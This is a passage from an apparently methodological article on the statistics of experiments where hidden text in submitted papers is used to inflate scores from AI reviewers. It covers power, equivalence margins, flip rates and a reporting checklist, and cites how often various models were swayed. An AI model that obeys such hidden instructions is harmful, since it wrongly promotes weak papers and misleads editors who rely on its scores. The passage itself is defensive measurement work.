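With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this comes to 1,855 papers. If the true difference is zero, that number gives about 60% power, not the 80% Singh reports, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and gives about 2,570 papers. At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected number is about 6,400.

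A report of no effect should therefore include the smallest shift the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the scores in Multi-Layered Review, that is 0.73 points. Kaplan reports this figure for each type of question. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was between 11 and 23 percentage points, so finding no change is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

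### Average harm and rare flips

An equivalence test on the mean can pass even when individual papers' scores have changed a lot. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. In 145, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they had answered different questions correctly. Theocharopoulos and colleagues' Arabic instruction would probably pass an equivalence test too. The mean shift was −0.05 over 484 papers, which would pass with a 0.25-point margin unless the differences had a standard deviation above 2.7, but 37.0% of outcomes changed.

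Changes can also be too rare to move the mean much. Suppose hidden text raises the scores of five papers out of 1,000 from 3 to 8 and doesn't change the rest. The mean shift is 0.025 points, with a 90% interval of 0.007 to 0.043, far inside the margin. A journal that relied on these scores would still accept five weak papers. If that matters, the experimenter needs a separate limit for the flip rate. Five flips in 1,000 would not be enough to show that the true rate is below 1%, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.05%.

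When there are no flips, the upper limit on the true flip rate is roughly three divided by the number of papers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini gave roughly 894 papers a clean score below 8, and none of them reached 8 with the hidden text, so the true rate for such papers is probably below 0.34%. With 30 papers and no flips, the rate could be as high as 10%.

For GPT-5.4, 9.50% of the low-scoring papers gained points and 1.78% reached 8 or more. That 1.78% is 15 of about 842 papers, and 13 of the 15 came from ICLR 2023, so the pooled rate does not describe any of the three conferences well.

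The total harm depends on how many authors hide instructions and how often the instructions work. If 1% of the more than 21,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 were low-scoring papers with hidden text, GPT-5.4 would promote about four of them at its rate, while GPT-4o mini would promote about 141 at its rate of 67.3%. For someone judging a single paper, only the chance that hidden text would promote that paper matters. Likewise, in a classroom, the average rise of 2.6 percentage points in Wanjura and colleagues' experiment could still change the grade of a student just below a boundary.

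### A reporting checklist

The software by Chandrahas summarises a comparison in one line, with the difference, its 95% interval, the test and p-value, and the number of items. Singh also asks for the margin, the number of items that changed, the required sample size and the individual results. For the ten papers, a short report could read:

*Ten papers, one run per version. The mean score rose from 5.8 to 6.8, a difference of 1.0 (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9). Six scores rose, one fell and three did not change. Three papers gained acceptance and one lost it. Exact signed-rank test with zeros removed: p = 0.0625.*

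A full report of an experiment on hidden text should give:

- the main measure, the test and any equivalence margin, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the scores
- the number of documents, how the researchers selected them, and the number of runs per version
- the model's dated version, the temperature, the reviewing prompt and the dates of scoring
- the number of refusals and invalid scores for each version, and how the analysis treated them
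- the mean clean and injected scores, and the mean difference with a 95% interval that treats documents as the sample
- the standard deviation of the differences, or the correlation between the two sets of scores
- the numbers of scores that rose, fell and stayed the same, with the average rise and fall
- the same counts for clean reruns and, if possible, for sham versions
- the number of verdicts that flipped in each direction, with the denominator for every percentage
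- the software and version, the treatment of zeros and ties, and whether the p-value is exact
- the number of instructions, models and measures tested, including those left out of the results, and any correction for multiple tests
- for a claim of no effect, the 90% interval, the margin and the smallest shift the experiment could reliably detect
- every score for every document, version and run, in a file that others can analyse
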